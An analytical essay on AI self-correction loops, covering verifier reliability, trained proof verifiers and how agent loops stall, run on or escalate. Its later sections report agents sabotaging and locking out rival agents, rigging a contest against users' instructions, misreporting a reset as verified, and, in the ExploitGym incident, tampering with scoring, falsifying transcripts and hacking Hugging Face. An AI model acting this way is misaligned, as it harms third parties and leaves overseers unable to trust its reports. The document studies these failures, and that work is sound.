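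How far to trust the output depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are right, *s* the probability that the verifier passes a right one, and *f* the probability that it passes a wrong one. Right candidates that pass make up a share *ps* of the total, and wrong ones that pass make up (1 − *p*)*f*. An accepted candidate is therefore right with probability

*ps*/(*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

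With *p* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.9, accepted work is right about 69 percent of the time if *f* is 0.1 and 96 percent if *f* is 0.01. Rejecting good work lowers this figure much less than accepting bad work does. If *s* falls to 0.45 while *f* stays at 0.01, accepted work is right 92 percent of the time, although the loop rejects more than half of its correct answers.

Hard problems need a much better verifier. If only one candidate in a hundred is right, a verifier with *s* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.01 approves slightly more wrong answers than right ones. With *f* = 0.1, an expert would have to read 12 approved answers, on average, to find each right one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) compare verifiers by this number of answers read per right answer, the reciprocal of the acceptance formula, in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*.

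### Training models to correct and to judge

An early approach trained the model to correct itself, without a separate judge. Google DeepMind's SCoRe (2024) used *reinforcement learning*, which makes a model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward. The model answered a question, revised its answer, and earned a reward if the revision was right, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one. Without the bonus, a model can learn to give its best answer first and change nothing. Before training, revising lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on competition maths problems by about 11 points, whereas afterwards it raised the score by about 4. The model had no answer key during the test, but its training had relied on one.

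A proof has no short final answer to check, so a verifier has to judge its reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek trained such a verifier. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors 0.5, and a fatally flawed one 0. The verifier learned to list each proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score, and it received more reward for closer predictions.

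Under this reward, the verifier could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score, even if the faults it reported did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second judge, again on expert scores, to check whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. Adding its verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The second judge also measured that improvement, so the figure is less independent than an expert's rating would be.

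Next, Shao and colleagues trained the generator, using the verifier's score as its reward. About a quarter of the reward depended on how accurately the generator assessed its own proof. Before this training, the generator tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them. Afterwards, scores on difficult olympiad problems kept improving as they allowed more rounds of self-review, up to seven after the first attempt.

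For the hardest problems, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each. It then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 reviews. Mathematicians checked the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

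These scores measure the whole system, so the trained verifier accounts for only part of them. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes another system that used existing models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to check and revise proofs. That system also solved five of the six olympiad problems, far more than those models solved without it.

Nie and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly. Their system, OSVerify, splits the judge's work between two components. One reads a proof in sections of different sizes and flags possible errors. The other, the validator, checks them one at a time to decide whether each is real and serious. This builds on the finding by Tyen and colleagues that models handle an error much better when given its location.

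The table shows results for OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, with every verifier set to reject at most 5 percent of correct proofs. Putnam100 contains competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research-level ones. Voting, the comparison method, takes many separate verdicts on the whole proof and rejects it if enough are negative. The columns on accepted proofs use the acceptance formula, assuming a fifth of all proofs are correct and 95 percent of those pass.

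| Verifier | Wrong proofs rejected, Putnam100 | Accepted proofs that are right, Putnam100 | Wrong proofs rejected, FirstProof-Eval | Accepted proofs that are right, FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 38% | 28% | 36% | 27% |
| OSVerify, untrained | 70% | 45% | 58% | 36% |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 90% | 70% | 62% | 39% |

Dividing the work helped on both tests, but training the validator helped much more on competition problems than on research problems. On a third test it made the verifier slightly worse. The results also don't account for the difficulty of choosing the right cut-off before knowing which proofs are correct.

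### Aletheia on unsolved problems

Luong and Mirrokni describe what Aletheia's verifier does but not how Google DeepMind trained it. On the company's own set of PhD-level exercises, Aletheia scored about 46 percent. Gemini Deep Think, the underlying model, peaked at about 38 percent on its own, even with more computation.

Unsolved problems are a harder test, because nobody can look up the answer. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Google DeepMind ran Aletheia in December 2025 on 700 problems listed as open in a database of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The verifier passed 212 answers, of which 12 were too ambiguous to grade. Mathematicians judged 137 of the other 200 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, so less than a third of the gradable answers were correct. The verifier approved flawed answers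 to more than a fifth of the 637 problems left without a technically correct answer.

The verifier still saved the mathematicians from reading hundreds of answers. But they graded only the answers it passed, so the results don't show how many correct answers it rejected.

Newer versions of Aletheia did better in February 2026 on FirstProof, a set of ten research questions whose proofs mathematicians had found but not yet released. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions, and each answered the same six questions. By majority expert opinion, nine of the 12 answers were right, although the experts were split over one of them. Aletheia had also submitted a wrong answer to a seventh question, but a final check with Gemini Deep Think removed it.

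The rise from about 32 to 75 percent doesn't prove that the verifier improved. The FirstProof questions were known to have proofs, while some of the Erdős problems may be far beyond any current system. If a verifier accepts 90 percent of correct candidates (*s* = 0.9) and 20 percent of wrong ones (*f* = 0.2), the share of accepted candidates that are correct rises from 33 to 75 percent when the share of correct candidates it receives rises from 10 to 40 percent. Feng and colleagues credit improvements in both the underlying models and the software around them.

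### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean needs no training. A person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and the program checks every step against fixed rules. Its verdict does not come from a model, so it counts as external feedback. Apart from bugs in the checker, *f* is zero for invalid formal proofs. Any proof it accepts is then valid, however rarely the generator succeeds and even if the loop has already made a million bad attempts.

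By August 2026, this method was being used on open research problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI released results by its model Astra on ten of them, all with Lean certificates. In principle, such a loop could keep extending mathematics without humans judging its proofs.

But Lean will also accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Of Aletheia's 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a version of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often a trivial one. In one case, Aletheia solved a problem exactly as Erdős had published it, but experts found his wording flawed. The other 13 answers addressed the intended question, but some of those solutions were already in print. Feng and colleagues initially counted five as new, but *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports four.

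In a Lean prover community (2026) discussion, Joseph Myers argued that formal proofs could help separate Aletheia's 137 flawed answers from its 63 correct ones, but would do little to show which results were interesting. He added that a system able to find its own mistakes could retry the problems it got wrong without human help. However, only a tiny part of the mathematical literature exists in Lean, so a system that must use Lean has fewer established results to build on.

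### Searching for the verifier's mistakes

A trained verifier, unlike a proof checker, becomes less trustworthy the longer a loop searches for an answer it will approve. Suppose the generator cannot solve a problem, and the verifier wrongly approves each attempt with probability 0.05. If the attempts are independent, a loop that stops at the first approval has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, chance of returning a wrong answer within 20 attempts.

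Aletheia's work on the seventh FirstProof question may be an example. It used about ten times as much computation as on any earlier problem, partly because it needed more exchanges to pass the verifier. One version submitted a correct proof, and the other submitted a critically flawed one.

Song and colleagues saw a similar effect when a model compared its answers in pairs and only the winners advanced to the next round. The gain generally shrank with each round. They attribute this to the verifier's errors, which matter more among the answers that survive. Training a generator against a fixed verifier is riskier, because the generator can learn which kinds of mistake earn a reward.

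Asking the same model for more verdicts has limited value because its repeated reviews share the same blind spots, as do reviews by two similar agents. Nie and colleagues found that the benefit of additional votes levelled off. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes agents for research in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma would go undetected if both the proposer and the verifier accepted it.

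A better remedy is to keep improving the verifier as the generator changes. Shao and colleagues retrained their verifier on new proofs that were difficult to judge. When mathematicians checked the contest results, the problems the system had fully solved were those whose proofs had passed all 64 reviews. The generator had also usually identified the real faults in its failed proofs. These results are encouraging evidence that the generator had not merely learned to get flawed proofs past the verifier, though they come from only 24 problems.

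Research papers remain harder to check. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI and report that in every one it found mistakes that OpenAI's own models had missed. Better verifiers can evidently still find errors that older ones missed. Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify as the judge for another system, where it helped settle three open conjectures, and experts confirmed the proofs.

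### Can a loop build its own verifier?

A loop that could train a better verifier from its own work would not depend on human experts for long. The simplest method is for a model to filter its own answers, train on those that pass, and repeat. Song and colleagues tried this with four Qwen-1.5 models on grade-school maths. Accuracy rose at first, but the gap in accuracy between filtered and unfiltered answers fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the size of the model.

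The smallest model's answers also became less varied. A single attempt was more likely to be right than before, but a large batch was less likely to contain any right answer. Song and colleagues suggest that the model could not recognise correct answers it rarely produced, so training on its own choices removed them.

The outcome can be worse when a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), Shafayat and colleagues rewarded a model for matching the most common answer among its own attempts. At first, it improved about as much as a model trained with the correct answers. With longer training, it learned to agree with itself on wrong answers, and its accuracy collapsed.

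DeepSeekMath-V2 came closer to producing its own training signal. To label a new proof, the system generated many reviews of it, then ran further checks on whether the reported faults were real. A proof got a low score if enough checks confirmed a serious fault, and full marks if no review found a genuine fault. This procedure replaced human scoring entirely in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

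Even so, the process started from expert scores, and people checked that it had not drifted. The validator in OSVerify likewise learned from labels produced by a model that could see a reference solution. Both projects got much more use out of a limited amount of outside judgement, but neither created a standard of correctness without it.

A loop doesn't need such judgements where someone has already written down complete rules, as in sudoku, chess or Lean. The extreme case is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003 that Ren and colleagues describe in their survey. It would rewrite its own code whenever it could prove that the change would increase its expected success. The proof would rule out changes that only seemed to be improvements, but only by the measure of success that the designers had written into the machine.

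How far trained verifiers have raised the limit therefore depends on the field. They have helped to raise it a long way in competition mathematics, where experts can supply clear scores and problems resemble one another. In research mathematics, they make large searches practical, but their approval is not reliable enough to replace an expert or a formal proof. There is much less reason to expect improvement outside mathematics and code, because most of the benefit of training the validator in OSVerify was lost even between competition and research problems. The small benefit that remained is still evidence against the claim that such skills don't transfer at all.

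The company with the server could try following DeepSeek's approach and pay engineers to score a few thousand plans. A verifier trained on their scores might learn to reject any deletion that lacked a recent connection log, and the agents would then have to run the command that reveals the accounting software. But if the engineers scored the plans only on money saved, the verifier would learn to approve the deletion.

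## Does a loop that is getting worse stop acting?

If nothing corrects the server agents and their plan gets worse with every round, the loop won't necessarily burn out, contrary to the last step of the argument. The models write the plan, but the harness controls whether there is another round. It typically starts one unless the model has declared the job finished or the run has hit a limit, and it doesn't check whether the plan is any good. Without outside intervention, falling quality can therefore end the loop only if it makes the agents more likely to stop.

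### How an agent decides that it is finished

An agent that decides for itself when to stop uses the same judgement it uses to look for mistakes. If it believes that nobody uses the database, it will count the deletion as a saving and report that the job is done. In the program-repair experiments by Gao and colleagues, the model often accepted wrong programs as finished in the same way.

Those loops stopped too early. A loop can also run for too long, even when the agent is a good judge of its work. Suppose each attempt at a task is right with probability *q*. The agent declares the job finished with probability *s* after a right attempt and *f* after a wrong one. The chance that the loop ends after any given attempt is

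*qs* + (1 − *q*)*f*

and the average number of attempts is one divided by that figure. As long as *s* is larger than *f*, the chance of ending falls when *q* falls. So an agent with any ability to recognise its failures will run for longer as its work gets worse.

The table compares two hypothetical agents that both stop 90 percent of the time after a correct attempt. After a wrong attempt, the lenient agent stops 30 percent of the time and the strict one 2 percent.

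| Attempts that are right | Lenient agent: average attempts | Lenient agent: final results that are wrong | Strict agent: average attempts | Strict agent: final results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.3 | 8% | 1.4 | 1% |
| 50% | 1.7 | 25% | 2.2 | 2% |
| 20% | 2.4 | 57% | 5.1 | 8% |
| 5% | 3.0 | 86% | 15.6 | 30% |
| 0% | 3.3 | 100% | 50 | 100% |

The strict agent is much better at telling success from failure, but on a task it can't do, it stops only when it mistakes a failure for a success, which takes 50 attempts on average. An agent that never made this mistake would keep trying indefinitely.

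The calculation assumes the agent never gives up. If an agent with perfect judgement had a one-in-ten chance of giving up after each failed attempt, it would make ten attempts on average at an impossible task, and about one run in 200 would still go past fifty. Deciding to give up is also harder than recognising a failed attempt, because the agent has to judge that the next attempt will fail too. An agent instructed to complete the task will usually respond to a failed attempt by trying something slightly different.

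Current agents seem to be poor at recognising when to stop. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a two-week trial in February 2026 in which twenty researchers tested six agents and tried to break them. The agents had email accounts, a chat server and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Shapira and colleagues place these agents at level 2 on a scale of autonomy, meaning that they can carry out well-defined parts of a task by themselves. A level-3 agent can also recognise that a task exceeds its competence and hand it to a person. According to the paper, an agent that gets stuck and waits doesn't qualify as level 3, because a level-3 agent has to monitor its own limits.

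Sometimes the problem is that nobody has defined when the job is finished. One instruction in the trial was to check for email and respond when appropriate. The instruction contained no condition for when an email was dealt with, so the agent kept answering the same emails with replies that might each have been sensible as a first response.

### Loops that go quiet

Notes from Zero describes a hackathon agent that is the closest match to a loop that burns out. Its owner had scheduled a *heartbeat*, a regular wake-up when the agent was supposed to read the announcements and forum, build a little more of the project, save its changes and write down what it had learned. It did this for a while and added some interesting features. Later it only counted replies, looked at a poll, found nothing urgent and answered "HEARTBEAT_OK".

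That phrase comes from OpenClaw, the software that Shapira and colleagues also used. By default, OpenClaw wakes an agent every 30 minutes and tells it to follow a checklist. If nothing needs attention, the agent replies with the phrase, and the software hides the reply. An agent can therefore wake up 48 times a day, achieve nothing and show its owner no sign of trouble.

Notes from Zero attributes the stall to the set-up. Nobody had defined what would make the project better, so the agent settled on the least work that satisfied the checklist. This is only one person's account, and it doesn't show that failed self-correction caused the stall. The agent had stopped revising the project rather than ruining it by revising too often.

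The agents in *Agents of Chaos* were also less active than their designers expected. They could have used heartbeats and scheduled jobs to pursue a goal over several days, but they very rarely did. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act independently. This trial supports the defender's case better than the hackathon does, because it covers several agents and two models. But Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure and did not measure how often agents asked for help.

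This tendency to stop may also weaken as models improve, which would make it a poor basis for a lasting brake. Anthropic observes that agents work until they complete their objective or meet an obstacle, and that more capable models work longer partly because they can get past more obstacles themselves.

A quiet loop can also start acting again. The server agents might report for three weeks that nothing needs attention, while keeping their passwords and their plan. When the next bill arrives and needs attention, the plan still contains the false sentence about the database.

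### Loops that repeat themselves

In the broadest count of how groups of agents fail, Cemri, Pan and their colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of runs and sorted the failures into a classification called MAST. Repeating earlier steps without progress made up 15.7 percent of the failures. Not recognising that the task was complete made up 12.4 percent, twice the share for stopping too early (6.2 percent). In another 6.8 percent, an agent went ahead with an unclear task instead of asking a question.

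These percentages, including the 15.7 percent for loops that get stuck, are shares of the failures, not of all runs. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Still, it suggests that when agents misjudge the end of a job, they more often continue too long than stop too soon.

An older experiment shows more clearly how a failing loop behaves. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Model has not Succeeded* (2024) tested whether language models could steer several agents across a grid to their destinations. The models never broke the rule that an agent must move to a neighbouring square. All but one of the failed runs failed because the agents took far more steps than they should have. In 77 percent of failures, agents began moving back and forth in one part of the map, and in the rest they took very long detours.

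The models had no external memory or planning tools, which would probably have helped. Still, the result shows that an agent can keep producing valid actions after it has stopped making progress. The server agents could similarly keep sending commands that the server accepts without returning an error. A verifier that checked one step at a time would be unlikely to flag the problem, because the fault is in the sequence.

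*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents carrying out investigations, suggests that repetition is not a reliable sign of failure. Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71 percent of its successful runs and 59 percent of its failed ones. Software could easily end a run at the first repeated step, but that rule would have stopped a larger share of the successes than of the failures. The study suggests that some repetition is a natural part of exploring a problem. A programmer, for example, has good reason to run the same test after every edit.

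A better rule would check for repetition without any change in the results. That works for an agent walking back and forth on a grid, but less well for one that changes one word of a plan every round, because each version is technically new.

### Loops that do more

Some loops keep producing work after most of it has become useless. In one of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents spent 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and submitted *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to the shared version. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 submitted 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 submitted 980, but few made it into the game. Many conflicted with each other, and the agents abandoned them. The share that succeeded fell steeply for these two models as the group grew from 10 agents to 80.

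Newer models merged most of their proposals. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so mainly by avoiding each other's files, while agents running Sonnet 5 did so even though they shared code. Every model's finished games were bad, with confusing interfaces and speeds unsuited to human players. The agents were very active, but Anthropic concluded that models have poor taste in games and need a lot of human direction.

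In Anthropic's job-queue experiment, failure seems to have directly caused the extra activity. In the run with 2.4 million requests, only 117 were accepted, or about one in 20,500. To get their jobs through, the agents had written small background programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second.

In a simple model, this can happen even if every agent acts sensibly for itself. Suppose the system accepts a fixed number of jobs per minute and chooses at random among the requests. An agent that doubles its requests while the others stay the same gets a larger share of the accepted jobs. If all the agents double their requests, their shares and the total number of accepted jobs stay the same, but each agent's success rate falls even further, which looks like a reason to send more. The cause is poor coordination more than poor self-correction, but the agents still act more as their success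 rates fall.

The background programs also keep running without further work from the model. One program sending 30 requests a second makes 108,000 requests an hour. The model could lose track of its task, or stop entirely, and the requests would continue until someone ended the program.

Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case study from the security company Mandiant, in which an accounting agent got into an execution loop without any attacker being involved. The agent made more than 15,000 calls to expensive online services in less than an hour, resulting in about $50,000 in cloud charges. The loop also disrupted live business transactions.

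*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives an explanation that is missing from the Help Net Security article. According to Churchill, who runs agents at the firm Workloft, the agent was checking a financial-services company's accounts for discrepancies when it found a corrupted empty value. The tool it called to format the record failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to correct the record. These details come from a company blog and need better confirmation. If they are right, the agent kept going because it correctly recognised that its attempts had failed, like the strict agent in the table.

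Computation can rise even when the agent makes attempts at a steady pace. As freeCodeCamp pointed out, an agent that rereads its earlier failures uses more computation on each retry. If every attempt adds the same amount of text to the prompt, the total amount read over *k* attempts is proportional to *k*(*k* + 1)/2. Ten attempts then require 55 units of reading and a hundred require 5,050, about 92 times as much. This growth is limited because a prompt can hold only so much text. When the prompt is full, the harness may shorten the record, and if it drops the failed attempts, the agent can repeat them.

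### What ended these loops

Something outside the agents ended most of these loops. The hackathon agent's owner noticed that progress had stopped and asked it about its last few heartbeats. The agent replied that it had been doing little except quick status checks. Nothing in the loop had treated this as a problem until the owner asked.

People also fixed the email agent, after more than one attempt. They first told it to devise its own way to track its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. That replaced the agent's judgement with the email system's record, a small piece of external feedback.

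The game-building groups had a 12-hour limit, and the path-finding runs counted as failures when they took too many steps. Most of the agents that Gao and colleagues assigned to fix real software bugs also ran until they had no actions left. Neither Help Net Security nor Churchill reports what stopped the accounting agent, though Churchill writes that it ran until it "was caught".

Agents do sometimes stop themselves, but not reliably. In Anthropic's experiments with agents that had conflicting goals, some agents gave up of their own accord, while other conflicts were still unsettled when time ran out.

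Churchill argues that a company needs a limit that the software checks before each paid action, because a spending report arrives after the money is gone. He imagines a cap that halts the accounting agent at its 200th call. At the average price per call, those 200 calls would have cost about $670. He also recommends that an agent stop and call in a person when it meets an error it can't resolve. The limit is much easier to enforce, because software can count calls, while the agent itself has to recognise that it can't resolve an error.

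Limits can fail too, often because they cover less than their designers think. If a company allows an agent $20 per run and a heartbeat starts a new run every 30 minutes, the agent can spend $960 a day without exceeding the limit. A limit on the model's own computation doesn't cover a background program the model has already started. And a spending limit doesn't prevent a cheap but harmful action, such as deleting a database.

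### Is the waste harmless?

A defender of the argument could accept that degrading loops often keep running but reply that they do little harm. An agent that checks a poll every half hour, or walks back and forth on a grid, wastes electricity and money but doesn't threaten anyone. And if its output gets bad enough, its commands will stop making sense and the server will reject them, so the loop will keep running without having any effect.

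This reply is right about many loops, including most of the ones above. But it assumes that agents lose the ability to write working commands at about the same time as they lose track of what the commands are for. The path-finding experiment suggests otherwise, because the models kept making legal moves long after those moves had stopped being useful. An agent may therefore be able to carry out a bad plan for a long time before its output becomes nonsense.

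The harm from repetition depends on the action. Reading the same log a thousand times changes nothing, and deleting a database twice is no worse than deleting it once. But each command to rent another server adds to the bill, and each extra email goes to a real person. Repeating such an action a thousand times can do damage even if doing it once would be harmless, so the harm can grow without the agent ever choosing a worse action.

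A loop can also harm others. Help Net Security reports that the accounting agent disrupted transactions as well as running up charges. A flood of requests like the one in the job-queue experiment could keep other users out of a shared system, even if no request was malicious.

Repeated failure can also lead an agent to more drastic methods. In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher who was not the agent's owner gave it a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting email, and its first suggestions didn't satisfy her. When she kept insisting, it looked for alternatives and proposed resetting its entire email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. She approved, and did so again when the agent checked. The agent reset the account and lost access to its mail. It announced that the reset was complete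 without properly verifying that the secret was gone.

A person was pushing the agent at every stage, so this was not an autonomous loop. The case still suggests the same danger as OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible tasks, in which GPT-5.6 Sol often went beyond its authorised target. The agent with the email account became less able to act, as expected of a failing loop under the argument, but only because it had destroyed part of what its owner had given it to use.

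The defender's reply is therefore strongest for agents that can only read files and write drafts, because they can fail repeatedly without changing anything that matters. It is much weaker for agents that can spend money, send messages or alter records, because they keep those permissions even when the quality of their work falls.

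## Have error-prone agent loops escalated in practice?

Most of the failing loops described so far wasted money or computing time without turning to more harmful methods. In two cases from the summer of 2026, the agents escalated to much more harmful actions, partly because they failed to correct a false belief.

In both cases, the agents worked on real computers and could see what their commands did, so the cases can't show what happens in a closed loop, where agents get no outside information. They are still relevant to the claim that agents with uncorrected mistakes will break down before they do serious harm.

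### Three agents rewriting one program

In Anthropic's experiment with conflicting goals, three copies of the same Claude model worked on one server. Each copy had to rewrite the server's program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others were there. Anthropic gave them four hours and ran the experiment 120 times with each model. It based the experiment on behavior it had seen from agents in ordinary use.

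The agents soon got in each other's way. Each was only following its own instructions, but whichever model they ran on, they quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other, and did so more and more aggressively. They locked each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised some of their own code.

The agents' behavior escalated in severity, from rewriting a program to attacking one another's work. Their activity also escalated, since some of the attacks repeated automatically. There is no sign that the agents got better at their assigned job.

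Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, some when all but one gave up, and some when all three accepted a truce. The rest never settled. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended in a lockout or never settled.

### How the mistake fed the conflict

An agent that believes others are attacking it has a reason to take further action, such as guarding its work or striking back. The false belief in this experiment therefore pushed the agents towards escalation. The mistake was easy to make because the server showed an agent that its work had disappeared but not why.

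An agent can reason sensibly from accurate feedback and still go wrong because it overlooked an explanation. In an invented example, an agent thinks there is a 20 percent chance that another agent is hostile, and then finds its own work gone. A hostile agent would cause this 90 percent of the time, and an ordinary fault 5 percent of the time. If the agent considers only these two explanations, its estimate of the probability of hostility rises to about 82 percent. If it had also allowed a 40 percent chance that the other agent had conflicting instructions, which would remove the work as often as hostility would, the same evidence would put hostility at only 32 percent and conflicting instructions at 64 percent.

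Retaliation then makes the mistake harder to correct. Once one agent has locked another's account, the second agent has real evidence of hostile behaviour. Its response gives the first agent similar evidence, which supports the mistaken belief that started the conflict.

In the runs that ended well, agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than being simply hostile. Many apologised in notes, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour, by Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, to a recurring failure to consider the other agents' goals. Failed correction therefore drove the escalation in this experiment, which often ended when agents did correct themselves.

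However, successful correction sometimes came late. Agents running Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, often locked the other agents out before agreeing to a truce. In one run, a Mythos Preview agent considered revoking the others' access and called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against the risk that the conflict would never end. A more capable agent can take such a step sooner. A truce an hour later may restore the accounts, but it would not help a customer who needed the server in the meantime.

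A truce between agents did not always give users what they had asked for. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to decide which version of the program ran best. In one contest, the agent writing in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust. It won, and the other agents gave up on their users' instructions.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they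 relied heavily on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They warn that the agents they used made mistakes and may have exaggerated how well the attackers coordinated.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of data called a *flag*. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into in the intended way, so some tasks were unintentionally impossible.

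From 7 July, OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and meant to keep them isolated from each other. But they all downloaded software from the same internal store. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered it could leave messages there and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files.

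At first, many of the messages were questions and requests. Agents soon began sharing ways to cheat, and some organised projects involving hundreds of others. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face passwords left exposed on the internet. The next morning it found a way to make the company's servers disclose data, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own code on them. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

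### The check that did not exist

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which gave them the right answer to every task. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got full marks by submitting those flags, without attacking anyone. But the agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail them if they had not used the intended flaw, a check that OpenAI had never set up.

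Their belief was reasonable because the instructions said that other approaches would fail, and the paper describing ExploitGym led them to expect a check of this kind. They could have reread both many times without finding the mistake, like the server agent rereading its evidence about the database.

The agents therefore tried to use deception to pass a check that did not exist. They tried to replace the test programs with easier ones, tamper with the scoring and falsify their transcripts. They thought that seeing a flag obtained by cheating would "poison" an agent's record, so they sometimes warned newcomers not to look at it, which kept them from an answer that would have passed.

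Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack on Hugging Face resulted from this work. An AI classified 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and judged that 97 showed interest in learning about the scorer or gaining access to it. Many also hoped to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts, but for about 60 percent, the scorer seemed to be their main reason for joining. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications closely.

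If the agents had known that no such check existed, many would probably have submitted their flags and ended their runs. They would still have cheated, and some might have attacked Hugging Face for other reasons. But the false belief gave them a reason to keep working and look for more access, so it seems to have driven the escalation.

### What the agents could learn

The agents got plenty of feedback about whether their methods worked, such as whether a password was valid or a server had returned a file. But they got almost no feedback about whether the attack was necessary, because submitting an answer ended the run and they never learned their score.

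Some agents tried to get around this by setting up small programs to report to the message board when the scorer ran. A few detected that something had read the flag, and one revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer. A report that an answer had passed could have exposed the false belief, but Wijk and colleagues do not describe any agent receiving one. The agent that proposed the idea removed its own program minutes before submitting, to avoid failing if the program malfunctioned.

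The agents were much better at correcting beliefs they could test. For example, their working environments sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, and the agents exchanged theories about the cause.

| Belief | Evidence available | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The scorer reads transcripts | Almost none before submitting an answer | Agents kept acting on it |
| Memory shortages cause the resets | Resets on machines that had enough memory | Agents largely abandoned it |
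| The time of the next resets is predictable | Whether resets came at that time | Predictions failed, though some agents made new ones |
| Hugging Face might host the test programs | A search of its systems | The search found no link, and the agent that ordered it seemed to lose interest |

This fits the argument's claim that missing information lets errors persist, because the agents had too little outside information to discover that their plan was pointless. But their errors didn't stop the loop. The feedback they did get made them better at breaking into computers and was enough for them to carry out the plan.

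### Whether errors slowed the agents

Errors often delayed individual projects. Agents overwrote each other's work, set off false alarms and posted messages under the wrong name. One proposed a risky step, gave the others only about 40 seconds to reply, and went ahead when nobody objected. By 13 July the agents still had no general way to fool the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues find it hard to tell how much of the coordination had helped the agents.

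The group also learned from some of its mistakes. After an accidental impersonation, agents began signing important messages with codes that others could verify. At least 19 agents adopted the system by the end of 13 July and sent 429 signed messages.

Even errors that ended one agent's run could help the other agents. Many experiments risked crashing the agent running them, so the organisers recruited volunteers, often ones with little time left. When one volunteer tried to force a reset and never returned, the others concluded within about ten minutes that the damage was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

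A group of agents can continue and learn from a mistake that ends one agent's run, but a lone agent can't. If a risky experiment disables an agent half the time, a loop with one agent has about a 3 percent chance of surviving five experiments. A group of 100 that uses one agent per experiment would have at least 95 left, with information about what happened to the others.

The methods for falsifying transcripts show how the group improved. On 9 July, agents could only add false text to the recorded result of a command. Two days later, they could make the record show a different command from the one that had run. At least 96 transcripts contained such changes, though all the ones Wijk and colleagues found were small tests. These agents had no intrinsic way to become more capable models, but together they achieved things that Wijk and colleagues think a similar agent probably could not have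 achieved alone.

The incident therefore shows all three kinds of escalation. Activity grew from one request for help to tens of thousands of messages. Severity grew from cheating on a test to breaking into another company. Competence grew more narrowly, in tools for hacking and deception.

### Did any agents refuse?

Agents did not always stop when they noticed a mistake. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One nevertheless reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Models in the contextual drag experiments similarly rejected a draft and then made similar errors, but these agents continued with something they knew they weren't supposed to do.

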